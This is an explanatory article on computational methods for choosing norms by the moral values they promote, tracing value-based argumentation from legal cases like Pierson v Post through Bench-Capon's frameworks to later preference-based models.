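# Ranking norms by the moral values they promote

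## Norms, values and orderings

Ranking norms by the moral values they promote is a method of choosing between rules. A town council, an airport authority or the designer of a software system may have more proposed rules than it can sensibly enact, and some will conflict. The method involves working out which values each rule promotes and how the society ranks those values, then looking for the set of rules that best promotes the highest-ranked ones. Since 2017 a group of artificial intelligence researchers, based mainly in Barcelona, has tried to define the method precisely enough for a computer to carry out. They took their notion of a value from value-based argumentation, a theory of how people who agree on the facts can still rationally disagree about what to do.

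Part of the practical need comes from the number of proposals. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) cites Madrid's online participation portal, which then held more than two thousand proposals open to residents. Nobody can weigh that many by hand, let alone all their possible combinations.

### Norms and norm systems

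A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or prohibits an action for a stated group of agents. An agent is whatever can act and choose: a person, a company, a program. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues write a norm as θ(ρ, ac), where θ stands for obligation, permission or prohibition, ρ for the addressee (the agents who must comply) and ac for the action. Suppose a town wants to regulate hired electric scooters and has four candidates:

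- Helmet: Obligation(riders, wear a helmet)
- Register: Obligation(riders, register by name)
- Anonymous: Permission(riders, hire without giving a name)
- No records: Prohibition(hire companies, store journeys)

Norms can be conventions as well as laws. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) count wearing dark clothes at a funeral as a norm.

In a normative multi-agent system, norms regulate the conduct of interacting agents, which may be humans or software. Researchers have long studied whether agents develop these norms as they meet new situations or a designer imposes them. They have also asked what makes a set of norms good. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) lists the usual aims: avoiding conflicts, keeping the rules few and simple, leaving agents as much autonomy as possible, and stability, meaning that no agent gains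 by deviating. Researchers have only recently added moral values to these aims.

Norm selection starts from a set of candidate norms, written N. A norm system, written Ω, is any set of norms from N that the society might enact together. This definition deliberately allows sets with incompatible or redundant norms, so the models restrict their search to sound norm systems, which have neither. For example, Register and Anonymous are incompatible because a town cannot both require riders' names and allow riders to withhold them.

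A norm can be redundant because a more general one covers it. A helmet rule for all riders already applies to riders under eighteen, so a separate rule for them would add nothing. Two norms can also be redundant because they are interchangeable, as when registering by name and showing an identity card at each hire would serve the same purpose.

Four candidates yield fifteen non-empty norm systems. Four of those contain both Register and Anonymous, which leaves eleven sound ones. In general, n candidates yield 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty norm systems, which is more than a million for twenty candidates.

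### What a value is

*Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) describes values as social or personal goods that are desirable in themselves, and gives liberty, equality and fraternity as typical examples. Safety, privacy and freedom of movement are also values in this sense. Values are more abstract than norms, which apply to particular situations.

A value is different from a goal, though the two are easy to confuse. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give the example of two colleagues, Trevor and Katie, who must travel to a conference in Paris. Trevor argues for the plane because it is quicker, and Katie argues for the train because it is more pleasant. They share the goal of being in Paris for the conference, so the goal cannot explain their disagreement. They disagree because Trevor values speed more than comfort, while Katie does the opposite.

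Bench-Capon and Atkinson distinguish three things that the everyday word "goal" can mean: the state of affairs that an action brings about, the features of that state that the agent acts to achieve (the goal proper), and the reason for wanting those features (the value). In the scooter town, fewer head injuries would be a goal and safety the value behind it. The council could also promote safety through another goal, such as fewer collisions. Two councillors could vote for the same norm because of different values, which is one reason people often agree on a rule more easily than on its justification.

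A value is distinct from any score attached to it, although in mathematics "value" usually means a number. Bench-Capon and Atkinson warn against confusing values with any numerical measure of an argument's strength, certainty or probability. Some models assign numbers to values for use in calculations, but these numbers only encode how much a society prefers each value. The number that a model gives a norm or norm system for the values it promotes is called value support. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) similarly treats a value as only a label and uses a separate ordering to record how well different options accord with it.

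A norm promotes a value when its aim advances that value, and demotes the value when its aim sets it back. The funeral convention promotes respect. Helmet and Register both promote safety, Register because it makes careless riders traceable, but Register also demotes privacy. No records promotes privacy, and Anonymous promotes both privacy and freedom of movement. Because the definition depends on a norm's aim, a helmet rule promotes safety even if most riders ignore it. That suits a council that has not yet tried the rule and can only reason from its purpose, but it also means a norm can count as promoting a value while doing little for it in practice.

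### Three values, three kinds of ordering

A value system is a set of values V and a preference ordering over them. Let V contain safety, freedom of movement and privacy. We write x ≻ y when the society strictly prefers x to y, x ~ y when it prefers them equally, and x ≽ y when either holds. Every ordering discussed here is transitive: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. The orderings differ in whether they allow ties and whether they allow gaps, which are pairs of values left uncompared.

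| Kind of ordering | Ties | Gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total order | no | no | safety ≻ freedom of movement ≻ privacy |
| Ranking | allowed | no | safety ≻ freedom of movement ~ privacy |
| Partial order | depends on the author | allowed | safety ≻ privacy, with freedom of movement compared with neither |

Usage of "partial order" varies. Serramia Amoros follows the stricter mathematical convention, under which a partial order has no ties and an ordering with both ties and gaps is a preorder. Serramia and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, use "partial order" for an ordering that may contain both. The kind of ordering affects how much a society can express. Three values can be arranged in six total orders, thirteen rankings, or twenty-nine orderings if both ties and gaps are allowed.

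When two values are equally preferred or not comparable, neither ranks above the other. Safety and freedom of movement are equally preferred if the authority has compared them and judged them equal. If they are not comparable, the authority cannot judge which one is preferred, or even whether they are equal.

The difference between tied and incomparable values matters when there is a third value. Suppose the society strictly prefers safety to privacy. If safety and freedom of movement are tied, the society must also prefer freedom of movement to privacy. If they are incomparable, its preference for safety over privacy doesn't determine how freedom of movement ranks against privacy. A council that treats incomparable values as tied therefore adds preferences that nobody has expressed.

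Gaps can also appear when people who each have a complete ordering pool their views, as Trevor and Katie do in one version of Bench-Capon and Atkinson's example. Both now want to avoid the boredom of travelling alone as well. Katie ranks her own comfort first, then avoiding boredom, then her own speed. Trevor ranks avoiding boredom first, then his own speed, then his own comfort. The lists can be joined at avoiding boredom, which they share because either both people are bored or neither is. Katie's comfort comes first in the merged ordering, followed by avoiding boredom. The ordering then splits, with Katie's speed on one branch and Trevor's speed and comfort on the other. It is only partial, although both original lists were total, because neither list relates Katie's speed to Trevor's.

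Serramia Amoros argues for rankings as a middle option between total orders, which forbid ties for no stated reason, and partial orders, which force the modeller to make arbitrary assumptions about the pairs left uncompared. The objection to partial orders is a fair point about calculation. It explains why a ranking would be useful to a method, but it does not show that a society has one.

### From an ordering of values to an ordering of norms

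The models that follow share the principle that a norm system is more preferred when the values it promotes are more preferred. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues adopted this principle in 2017. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, also uses it, in a method based on preferences that doesn't need numerical ratings of how far each norm promotes each value.

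Sometimes the principle is enough to rank two sets of norms. Serramia Amoros imagines four norms and three values, where v₁ is preferred to v₂ and v₃, and those two are tied. Norm n₁ promotes all three values, while n₂ promotes only v₁, n₃ only v₂ and n₄ only v₃. The principle ranks {n₁, n₂} above {n₃, n₄} because the first set promotes every value the second does, and also v₁. Serramia Amoros also prefers {n₁, n₂, n₃} to {n₁, n₂}, reasoning that adding a norm is better even if it promotes a less preferred value. This is a separate assumption that does not follow from the principle alone.

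The scooter town is less tidy. Let its ordering be safety ≻ freedom of movement ≻ privacy, and compare Helmet with Anonymous. Helmet promotes the most preferred value and Anonymous promotes the other two. One might try giving the values numbers that respect the ordering and adding them up:

| Safety | Freedom of movement | Privacy | Helmet | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
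| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

All three rows are consistent with the town's ordering, but each leads to a different verdict. An ordering ranks the values without specifying how much more important one is than another, and the comparison between two norms can depend on that.

Several norms may also promote the same value. Helmet and Register both promote safety, so the town has to decide how much a second safety norm adds. If it counts each time a norm promotes a value, {Helmet, Register} promotes safety, the top value, twice and looks better than {Helmet, No records}. If it considers only which values the set promotes, {Helmet, No records} is better because it promotes privacy as well as safety. If demotion counts too, Register becomes less appealing under either method.

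Even a complete ordering of single norms would not be enough to decide what to enact, because the town enacts norms in sets. Choosing Register excludes Anonymous, the only candidate that promotes freedom of movement. What the town gives up by choosing Register therefore depends on which other norms it could have enacted.

Behind these difficulties lie three questions, and the models differ mainly in how they answer them.

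The simplest models are given a list of the values that each norm promotes, but people may disagree about what belongs on the list. One councillor may say only that Register promotes safety. Another may add that it demotes privacy, and a third that it demotes freedom of movement, because some people will stay at home rather than give their names. A mistake in the list carries through to the result, however carefully the society has ordered its values.

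Lifting derives an ordering of sets from an ordering of their members. The members of a norm system are norms, but the society has ordered values, so its preferences over values must first be turned into preferences over single norms. Serramia Amoros calls this step grounding. The main point of dispute is whether many norms that promote lesser values can together outweigh one norm that promotes the highest.

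Two parties can agree on the consequences of a policy and still choose differently because they order values differently. In Bench-Capon and Atkinson's example, a higher income tax rate may reduce inequality and a lower one may encourage enterprise, so a party that prefers equality and one that prefers enterprise may choose different rates. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues assume that the society has a single ordering of values and that the authority knows it.

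*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* starts instead from individual agents. It defines an agent's value system as an ordering of the options themselves, which the agent reaches by giving each value a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose two residents agree that Register scores 1 for safety and 0 for privacy, and that Anonymous scores the reverse. A resident who gives safety a weight of 0.7 and privacy 0.3 will choose Register, while one who gives them 0.4 and 0.6 will choose Anonymous. Because they already agree on the scores, better information about the norms would not settle their disagreement. A council that needs a single ordering therefore has to side with one of them or find a defensible way to combine their orderings.

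## From the purposes of legal rules to value-based argumentation, 1993–2003

Courts regularly face a choice like the council's, when two legal rules apply to the same case and lead to opposite decisions. The judge must follow one rule and give reasons. In 1993 Don Berman, a lawyer, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, argued that the reasons lie in the purposes the rules serve. Over the next ten years Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, built on their argument to create value-based argumentation.

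Berman and Hafner's paper, *Representing Teleological Structure in Case Based Legal Reasoning*, responded to the programs that then modelled argument from precedent. ("Teleological" means concerned with purposes.) These programs describe a case by its factors, which are typical patterns of fact that are either present or absent and favour one side. They then look for past cases with the same factors. According to Bench-Capon in *Special Issue in Memory of Carole Hafner*, the lasting problem with this approach is what to do when no precedent matches. The program can list how the new case differs from the old ones, but it cannot determine which differences matter.

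### The fox, the ducks and the fish

Berman and Hafner worked with three cases about wild animals. The best known is Pierson v Post, which New York's Supreme Court of Judicature decided in 1805. Lodowick Post was hunting a fox with hounds on an empty beach when Jesse Pierson killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued and won. Pierson's name comes first in the title because he appealed, as the Ames Foundation's *Pierson v. Post* explains. Post's side argued that a hunter has an exclusive right to an animal while pursuing it. The court found for Pierson because Post had never possessed the fox.

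In Keeble v Hickeringill, Keeble made a living by luring wild ducks to his own pond and shooting them for sale. Hickeringill maliciously fired guns to scare the ducks away, and Keeble won the case. In Young v Hitchens, both men were commercial fishermen. Young had almost closed a net about half a mile long when Hitchens sped into the gap and caught the fish, and the court ruled for Hitchens.

| Case | Factors for the hunter | Factors for the person who interfered | Winner |
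|---|---|---|---|
| Pierson v Post | none | no possession | Pierson, who interfered |
| Keeble v Hickeringill | livelihood, own land | no possession | Keeble, the hunter |
| Young v Hitchens | livelihood | no possession, rival's livelihood | Hitchens, who interfered |

The decisions in Pierson and Keeble do not determine the outcome of Young. Like Keeble, Young was earning a living, but he did not own the water, and his rival, Hitchens, was earning a living too. In *The Missing Link Revisited*, Bench-Capon arranged the combinations of factors in a partial order and added the preferences that the two earlier decisions reveal. The resulting order was consistent with a decision for either Young or Hitchens.

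The judges' stated purposes supply the missing reason. The majority in Pierson ruled "for the sake of certainty, and preserving peace and order in society" (New York Courts, *Pierson v. Post*). It feared that a right based on mere pursuit would lead to endless lawsuits. In Keeble the court wanted to encourage a trade that supplied the nation's markets, and this outweighed certainty. In Young the same fish would reach the same markets whoever landed them. Encouraging trade therefore favoured neither fisherman, leaving certainty as the reason to decide for Hitchens.

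### Rules that take their priority from values

Bench-Capon and Sartor, in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (2003), made this reasoning exact. In their model each factor favours one outcome, and deciding for that outcome promotes one value. A rule ⟨F, o⟩ links a set of factors F to the outcome o that they all favour. The function rval collects the values that the factors in a rule promote, and it determines which of two rules has priority:

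r₁ ≻ r₂ if and only if rval(r₁) ≻ rval(r₂)

Two rules attack each other when they have opposite outcomes. A rule defeats any rule it attacks unless the attacked rule has priority. Preferences between sets of values can come from precedent. If r₁ and r₂ both applied to a past case and the court followed r₁, a lawyer may infer that r₁ had priority, and therefore that its values rank higher than those of r₂.

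With the factors in the table, Post has no case at all, yet one judge, Brockholst Livingston, dissented in his favour. Livingston thought fox hunting useful enough to deserve the law's protection. Bench-Capon and Sartor acknowledge the limitation and point out that a different choice of factors would give Post something to argue. Suppose we add the factor that Post was hunting vermin. The case then turns on two rules:

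- r₁: if the hunter did not have possession, find for Pierson. This promotes clarity of the law.
- r₂: if the hunter was destroying vermin, find for Post. This promotes pest control.

If neither clarity nor pest control is preferred, the two rules defeat each other and the model supports neither decision. The majority's decision implies {clarity} ≻ {pest control}, while Livingston's dissent implies the reverse. In Keeble, the hunter's livelihood outweighed his lack of possession. If productivity is the value behind protecting a livelihood, the full ordering is {productivity} ≻ {clarity} ≻ {pest control}.

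This inference depends heavily on the choice of factors. Keeble also owned the pond. If ownership counts as a factor that promotes property rights, his victory shows only that {productivity, property} ≻ {clarity}. Hitchens's lawyer could then claim that clarity outranks productivity alone, which would explain why Young lost. A lawyer who ignores Keeble's ownership has to rank productivity above clarity, but can still explain Young's defeat, because a decision for Hitchens promotes both values and a decision for Young promotes only productivity.

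Both accounts fit all three decisions, but they would differ on a case in which someone scared ducks away from a person who shot them for a living on common land. The account that ignores ownership favours the hunter, and the other favours the person who scared the ducks. Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest preferring a theory that explains more cases, is consistent, uses fewer factors and relies less on preferences that no precedent supports. These tests can conflict, since leaving out a factor makes a theory simpler but also easier to challenge. Past decisions are therefore evidence of how a society orders its values, but they may not be enough to determine that order.

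The account that ignores the pond also needs the preference {productivity, clarity} ≻ {productivity}. Bench-Capon and Sartor expect people to accept in most cases that promoting more values is better, but they don't make this a general rule, because promoting one of two incompatible values may be better than promoting both. Serramia Amoros later made a similar assumption that adding a norm is an improvement.

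A rule may also fail to promote the value people attribute to it. *Legal Fictions in Pierson v. Post* argues that Livingston's case rested on a fiction, because fox hunting was an elaborate and expensive sport that served no important public purpose. If so, r₂ does not promote pest control, and we cannot infer from the majority's decision how the court ranked pest control against clarity.

### Perelman's audiences

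The majority and Livingston could disagree without either being mistaken. Chaim Perelman, a philosopher of law, had argued that this is normal in disputes about what to do. When people oppose each other over a decision, he wrote, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation". They may disagree about which rule applies, which ends to consider, what the values mean or how to describe the facts. Unlike a mathematical proof, which compels anyone who can follow it, an argument for a decision has to persuade a particular audience, and its strength depends on that audience's values.

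In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon add the philosopher John Searle's idea of direction of fit. Beliefs have to fit the world, and since there is only one world, a question of fact has a right answer. When people act, they try to make the world fit their wishes, and they can reasonably wish for different futures. Law also allows this kind of disagreement. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that the US Supreme Court decided almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018 by five votes to four.

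In *Agreeing to Differ* (2002), Bench-Capon gives the example of university funding in Britain. Academics argued that universities needed more money to maintain their standards, and the government replied that this would mean raising taxes. The academics could accept this as a real objection and still deny that it defeated their argument, because that depended on how one ranked university standards against the values that lower taxes promote.

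Because arguments appeal to values, a speaker may need different arguments for different audiences. Bench-Capon and Atkinson recall how Britain's Conservatives defended tax cuts for high earners in the 1980s. At party conferences, where many were high earners, it was enough to say that people deserved to keep more of their earnings. The Conservatives told the wider public that the benefits would trickle down to everyone.

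Bench-Capon adopted only part of Perelman's account. In his model, the parties agree on the arguments, on which arguments attack which, and that every value involved has worth. They differ only in how they order the values, so the model identifies an audience by its ordering alone.

### The framework of 2003

Bench-Capon's model extends the argumentation framework that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. Dung's framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which, and it ignores their content. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set is a preferred extension. We will call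 a preferred extension an accepted set. It is a coherent position that someone could hold in the dispute.

Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), defines a value-based argumentation framework (VAF) as a five-part structure ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩:

- AR is a finite set of arguments.
- attacks is a relation between arguments, in which no argument attacks itself.
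- V is a non-empty set of values.
- val is a function that gives each argument one value from V, the value that accepting the argument promotes or defends.
- P is the set of possible audiences, each with its own preferences among the values.

In Dung's framework every attack succeeds. In a VAF an attack may fail, and Bench-Capon calls a successful attack a defeat. For an audience a:

A defeats B if and only if A attacks B and a does not strictly prefer val(B) to val(A)

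An attack therefore succeeds if the attacker's value ranks higher, if both arguments have the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values. To find what an audience accepts, we delete the attacks that fail and apply Dung's definitions to the rest. An audience can accept two arguments even when one attacks the other, as when Katie grants that the plane is faster and still takes the train. Experimenters did not study whether people reason this way until later.

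The function val fixes in advance which value each argument promotes, which is a strong assumption. In *Arguments About Values*, Verheij (2013) objects that a VAF leaves no room to argue about this. His example is tax relief on mortgage interest in the Netherlands. A free-market liberal could say that the relief demotes a free housing market, while another liberal could say that it promotes low taxes for people with high incomes. They would have to agree on what the policy promotes and demotes before a VAF could represent their dispute. Val also allows only one value per argument, a restriction that later models dropped.

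### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Bench-Capon illustrates the framework with a problem from the philosophy of law. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He is about to fall into a coma, so he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin. The question is whether he was justified and whether he owes her compensation. The dispute involves four arguments, A to D, and two values, life and property. D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A.

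| Argument | Value | If life ≻ property | If property ≻ life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Hal may use another's property to save his life | life | accepted | accepted |
| B: It is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights | property | accepted | rejected |
| C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | property | rejected | accepted |
| D: Nobody should die for being too poor to pay, so Hal need not compensate her | life | accepted | accepted |

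An audience that ranks life above property accepts D, which defeats C. Nothing else defeats B, but B's attack on A fails because A has the preferred value. This audience accepts {A, B, D}, so it finds Hal justified and doesn't require him to pay.

An audience that ranks property above life also accepts D, since nothing attacks it, but D's attack on C fails. C then defeats B, which has the same value. B is the only argument against A, so this audience accepts {A, C, D}. It also finds Hal justified but requires compensation.

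An argument is objectively acceptable if it belongs to every accepted set of every audience, and subjectively acceptable if it belongs to at least one accepted set of at least one audience. In practice, Bench-Capon uses "subjectively acceptable" for arguments that some audiences accept and others reject. An argument that no audience accepts is indefensible. In Hal's case, A and D are objectively acceptable, while B and C are only subjectively acceptable. If we ignored the values and let every attack succeed, D would defeat C and B would defeat A, so Hal would have no justification.

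"Objective" here means only that every audience reaches the same verdict given the current arguments. A new argument can change that verdict. Suppose someone adds argument F, that Hal endangers Carla's life by taking the insulin. F, whose value is life, attacks A. C attacks F because proper compensation would remove the danger. An audience that prefers life now rejects C, accepts F and condemns Hal. Only an audience that prefers property still accepts A, even though A's value is life.

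The facts can resolve this. If Hal checked that Carla had plenty of insulin, F is wrong, whatever one's values. Bench-Capon represents this by treating fact as a value that every audience must rank first. The factual argument then defeats F for every audience, and A is objectively acceptable again. If the facts are uncertain, two factual arguments may attack each other. Since they have the same value, no ordering of values can decide between them, and an audience can have two accepted sets.

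### When an audience has a single accepted set

In Dung's framework, arguments that attack each other in a cycle can produce several accepted sets or only an empty one. Bench-Capon proved that values remove this problem when every cycle of attacks includes arguments that promote different values. Each audience then has exactly one accepted set, and that set is not empty.

The proof begins with a cycle of attacks, which must involve at least two values. The audience ranks one of these values lowest. Somewhere in the cycle, an argument with that value attacks an argument with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. The same happens in every cycle, so the remaining attacks form no cycles.

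Without cycles, at least one argument has no attackers left. Otherwise we could keep moving from each argument to one of its attackers and, because there are finitely many arguments, eventually return to one we had already visited. The audience accepts every argument without attackers, rejects the arguments that these defeat, and repeats this with the rest. It never has a choice, so it can end with only one accepted set.

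Frolov (2022), in *On the Bench-Capon Value-Based Argumentation Framework*, applies the framework to a dispute between two people about vaccination. One gives six arguments that promote public safety, and the other gives five that promote personal safety. Without values, there are two accepted sets of arguments, each containing all of one person's arguments. Once an observer ranks the two values, only one set remains.

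Audiences with opposite value orderings can also reach the same conclusion. In *Agreeing to Differ*, Bench-Capon considers a cycle of four arguments, in which 1 attacks 2, 2 attacks 3, 3 attacks 4 and 4 attacks 1. If two values alternate around the cycle, one audience accepts {1, 3} and the other accepts {2, 4}. If 1 and 2 share one value while 3 and 4 share the other, both audiences accept {1, 3}. Whether the audiences agree in this example depends only on which arguments share a value.

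Bench-Capon thinks it reasonable to exclude cycles within one value because he considers them a sign of faulty reasoning or of a dilemma that people should resolve first. Excluding them is less convincing when the aim is to choose norms. One councillor may want scooters on the road to keep pedestrians safe, and another may want them on the pavement to keep riders safe. Both argue from safety, so each argument defeats the other however the town orders its values. The council could treat pedestrian safety and rider safety as separate values, but it would then have to rank them.

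Finding what one audience accepts is quick, but checking whether an argument is acceptable to all audiences can take much longer, because n values can be ordered in n! ways, which is more than three million for ten values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that deciding subjective acceptance is NP-complete and deciding objective acceptance is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Bench-Capon expected this to matter little in practice, since many disputes involve only two values.

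### Must an audience rank every pair of values?

Statements of the theory differ on whether an audience must have a total order of values. Bench-Capon's 2003 definition requires only a partial order, in which preferences are transitive, no value is preferred to itself, and no two values are preferred to each other. He explicitly allows pairs with no preference between them. Yet in the same paper he gives the number of audiences as the factorial of the number of values, which is the number of total orders. Bench-Capon and Atkinson later defined audiences as total orders, although the combined ordering in their Paris example was partial. Atkinson and Bench-Capon refer simply to "orderings" and allow a model to include only some of them.

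The difference affects both main results. The proof that each audience has a single accepted set assumes that one value in the cycle ranks below the others. If an audience has no preference between two values, and two arguments promoting them attack each other, both attacks succeed and there are two accepted sets. If three such arguments attack one another in a cycle, the only accepted set is the empty one.

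Objective acceptance changes as well. In the original four-argument version of Hal's case, every attack succeeds for an audience that has no preference between life and property, so that audience accepts {B, D} and rejects A. Hal is therefore justified according to anyone who ranks one value above the other, whichever comes first, but not according to someone who is undecided. A is objectively acceptable only if we exclude the undecided audience.

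This odd result follows from the rule that an attack succeeds unless the audience prefers its target's value. The rule does not distinguish an audience that judges two values equal from one that cannot compare them. A council that has not yet ranked all its values could therefore reject an argument it would accept under any complete ranking.

### What the ordering does in a VAF

In a VAF, the ordering of values matters only when one argument attacks another. The scooter town's safety argument for Helmet conflicts with none of the other proposals, so every audience accepts it, including one that ranks safety last.

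The argument for Register, also from safety, is attacked by two arguments for Anonymous, one from freedom of movement and one from privacy, and it attacks both in turn. Under the ordering safety ≻ freedom of movement ≻ privacy, the argument for Register defeats both. With numerical weights, the two lesser values could together outweigh safety, as in the earlier comparison of Anonymous with Helmet. But a VAF never adds values up, so the argument for Register would defeat any number of arguments for Anonymous from freedom of movement and privacy.

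Bench-Capon and Sartor's legal model can express preferences that a VAF cannot, because it compares sets of values. For example, productivity and property together can outrank clarity even if clarity outranks productivity alone. However, the audience has much less to specify in a VAF, since it orders only the individual values rather than all the sets they can form.

Comparing arguments in pairs also makes it hard for a council to represent a budget. Suppose the town can afford to enforce any two of Helmet, Register and No records, but not all three. No two of these norms conflict, so no argument for one attacks an argument for another, and every audience accepts all three. The council could write a separate argument for each affordable pair of norms, but a pair such as Helmet and No records promotes both safety and privacy, and val assigns each argument only one value.

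## Several values at once, and agents that weigh norms, 2004–2017

To use a VAF, a council needs a list of arguments with a value attached to each. Bench-Capon's 2003 definition does not explain how to draw up that list. Over the next few years, Katie Atkinson, working with Bench-Capon and Peter McBurney, developed a way to produce the arguments from a description of the situation. In these descriptions, one action often promoted several values, or promoted a value for one person while demoting it for another. Bench-Capon and others later used the same method to ask when an agent has good reason to follow or break a norm.

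### A pattern for arguments about what to do

The traditional pattern for such arguments goes back to Aristotle. A traveller has to be in London at 4.15, the 2.30 train will get there in time, and so the traveller decides to catch the 2.30. Bench-Capon and Atkinson object that this ignores better alternatives and bad side effects, and does not explain why being in London matters. Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, dealt with the alternatives and side effects by treating the conclusion as provisional, so that it stands until someone raises a good objection. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, in *Justifying Practical Reasoning*, extended Walton's pattern. The developed version has five parts, shown here for the scooter town's helmet rule:

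- Circumstances: few riders wear helmets.
- Action: the town obliges riders to wear them.
- New circumstances: most riders wear helmets, and some people hire scooters less often.
- Goal: fewer riders suffer head injuries.
- Value: safety.

A negative version of the pattern recommends an action because it avoids circumstances that would demote a value.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, list seventeen critical questions that an opponent can put to such an argument. A councillor might doubt that few riders wear helmets, or that a rule would change their habits. She might object that a lower speed limit could prevent as many injuries, or that the rule could demote freedom of movement. She might also question whether the value is legitimate. Each objection is an argument that attacks the original, so the questions supply the attacks in a VAF.

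The last of the seventeen questions asks whether other people will do their part. To represent this, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a situation as a set of states connected by joint actions. A joint action consists of one action by each agent, whether or not the agents are cooperating. Every transition from one state to another carries a label for each value:

δ(q, q′, v) = +, − or =

The label records whether moving from state q to state q′ promotes value v, demotes it or leaves it unaffected. An agent has a reason to do its part in a transition if the transition promotes one of its values, and a reason not to if it demotes one.

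### Two travellers and a partial order

Bench-Capon and Atkinson model Trevor and Katie's trip to Paris with two states, both travellers in Liverpool and both in Paris, and four joint actions, since each can take the train or the plane. All four actions connect the same two states, so a label that depends only on the states cannot distinguish them. In this example the values depend on how the two travel, and later versions of the model let an action itself promote or demote a value.

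The transitions yield four arguments, and the wish for company adds two more.

| Argument | Value |
|---|---|
| A1: Katie should take the train | Katie's comfort |
| A2: Katie should take the plane | Katie's speed |
| A3: Trevor should take the train | Trevor's comfort |
| A4: Trevor should take the plane | Trevor's speed |
| A5: both should take the train | avoiding boredom |
| A6: both should take the plane | avoiding boredom |

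Two arguments attack each other if nobody could follow both. For example, A1 and A6 attack each other because Katie cannot travel by both train and plane.

Suppose first that neither traveller distinguishes their own comfort or speed from the other's. Katie, who ranks comfort first, accepts {A1, A3, A5}, in which both take the train. Trevor, who ranks avoiding boredom first and speed second, has two accepted sets, one with both on the train and one with both on the plane, because A5 and A6 promote the same value and defeat each other. The plane is also faster, which could break the tie, but val gives A6 only one value, so the VAF cannot use that fact.

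Neither traveller can bring about A5 or A6 alone, so they need a joint decision. Bench-Capon and Atkinson now treat Katie's comfort and speed as different values from Trevor's. They merge the two lists into a partial order, joining them at avoiding boredom. The table gives the outcome for three pairs of lists.

| Katie's order | Trevor's order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| comfort ≻ company ≻ speed | company ≻ speed ≻ comfort | both take the train |
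| comfort ≻ company ≻ speed | speed ≻ company ≻ comfort | Katie takes the train, Trevor the plane |
| company ≻ comfort ≻ speed | company ≻ speed ≻ comfort | both take the train, or both take the plane |

("Company" is short for avoiding boredom.) In the first row, nothing defeats A1, because Katie's comfort ranks first in the merged order. A1 defeats A2 and A6. A5 then has no remaining attacker and defeats A4, so A3 survives too. The order leaves some values unranked against each other, but this doesn't affect the result, because no argument from Katie's speed attacks an argument from Trevor's speed or comfort.

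In the third row the travellers agree that company matters most but have two ways of getting it. Bench-Capon and Atkinson say that they must choose between Katie's comfort and Trevor's speed, perhaps by asking who feels more strongly or who is more willing to give way. Ranking comfort against speed would still not settle the choice inside the VAF, because A5 and A6 both promote company and would go on defeating each other. The travellers also need to count comfort as a second value of A5 and speed as a second value of A6.

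Merging the lists was also easy because they had only one value in common. If they had shared two values and ranked them in opposite orders, merging the lists would have produced a contradiction.

### Arguments that promote several values

In *Preference-based argumentation*, Kaci and van der Torre (2008) drop the limit of one value per argument. They replace val with a function arg, where arg(v) is the set of arguments that promote value v. An argument may belong to several of these sets, or to none if its only role is to attack other arguments.

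A preference between two values now becomes a preference between two sets of arguments. If the scooter town ranks safety above privacy, then arg(safety) ranks above arg(privacy). But to decide whether one argument defeats another, we have to compare the two arguments themselves. Kaci and van der Torre therefore have to do the reverse of lifting, and derive an ordering of single arguments from preferences between sets. They consider three ways to read the town's preference:

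- Every safety argument ranks above every privacy argument.
- The best safety argument ranks above the best privacy argument.
- The worst safety argument ranks above the worst privacy argument.

A VAF implicitly uses the first reading, which cannot be satisfied when one argument promotes both values, because that argument would have to rank above itself. The other two readings allow many orderings, so each needs a rule for choosing one. Kaci and van der Torre combine best-against-best with an "optimistic" rule, which places every argument as high as the preferences allow, and worst-against-worst with a "pessimistic" rule, which places every argument as low as possible.

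Suppose the town has three proposals. Register promotes safety, and No records promotes privacy. A new proposal, Sealed register, promotes both values by requiring riders to register under a code that only a court can match to a name. The town would adopt at most one kind of register, so the arguments for Register and Sealed register attack each other.

The optimistic method fills the levels from the top. The top level holds every argument that does not promote privacy, the less preferred value, and only Register qualifies. A safety argument now outranks every privacy argument, which satisfies the preference, so the other two arguments share the second level. Register defeats Sealed register, and the council accepts Register and No records.

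The pessimistic method fills the levels from the bottom. The bottom level takes every argument that does not promote safety, the more preferred value. Here that is only No records. Register and Sealed register share the level above and defeat each other. To avoid arbitrary choices, Kaci and van der Torre accept only the arguments that nothing defeats, then those that the accepted arguments defend, and so on. The result is Dung's grounded extension. In this example, the council accepts only No records and remains undecided about the register.

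Both results are odd, because Sealed register promotes everything that Register promotes, and privacy as well. The optimistic ordering ranks it below Register because privacy is a less preferred value, and the other method ranks the two level. Bench-Capon and Sartor had expected people to accept in most cases that promoting more values is better, but neither method ranks Sealed register above Register.

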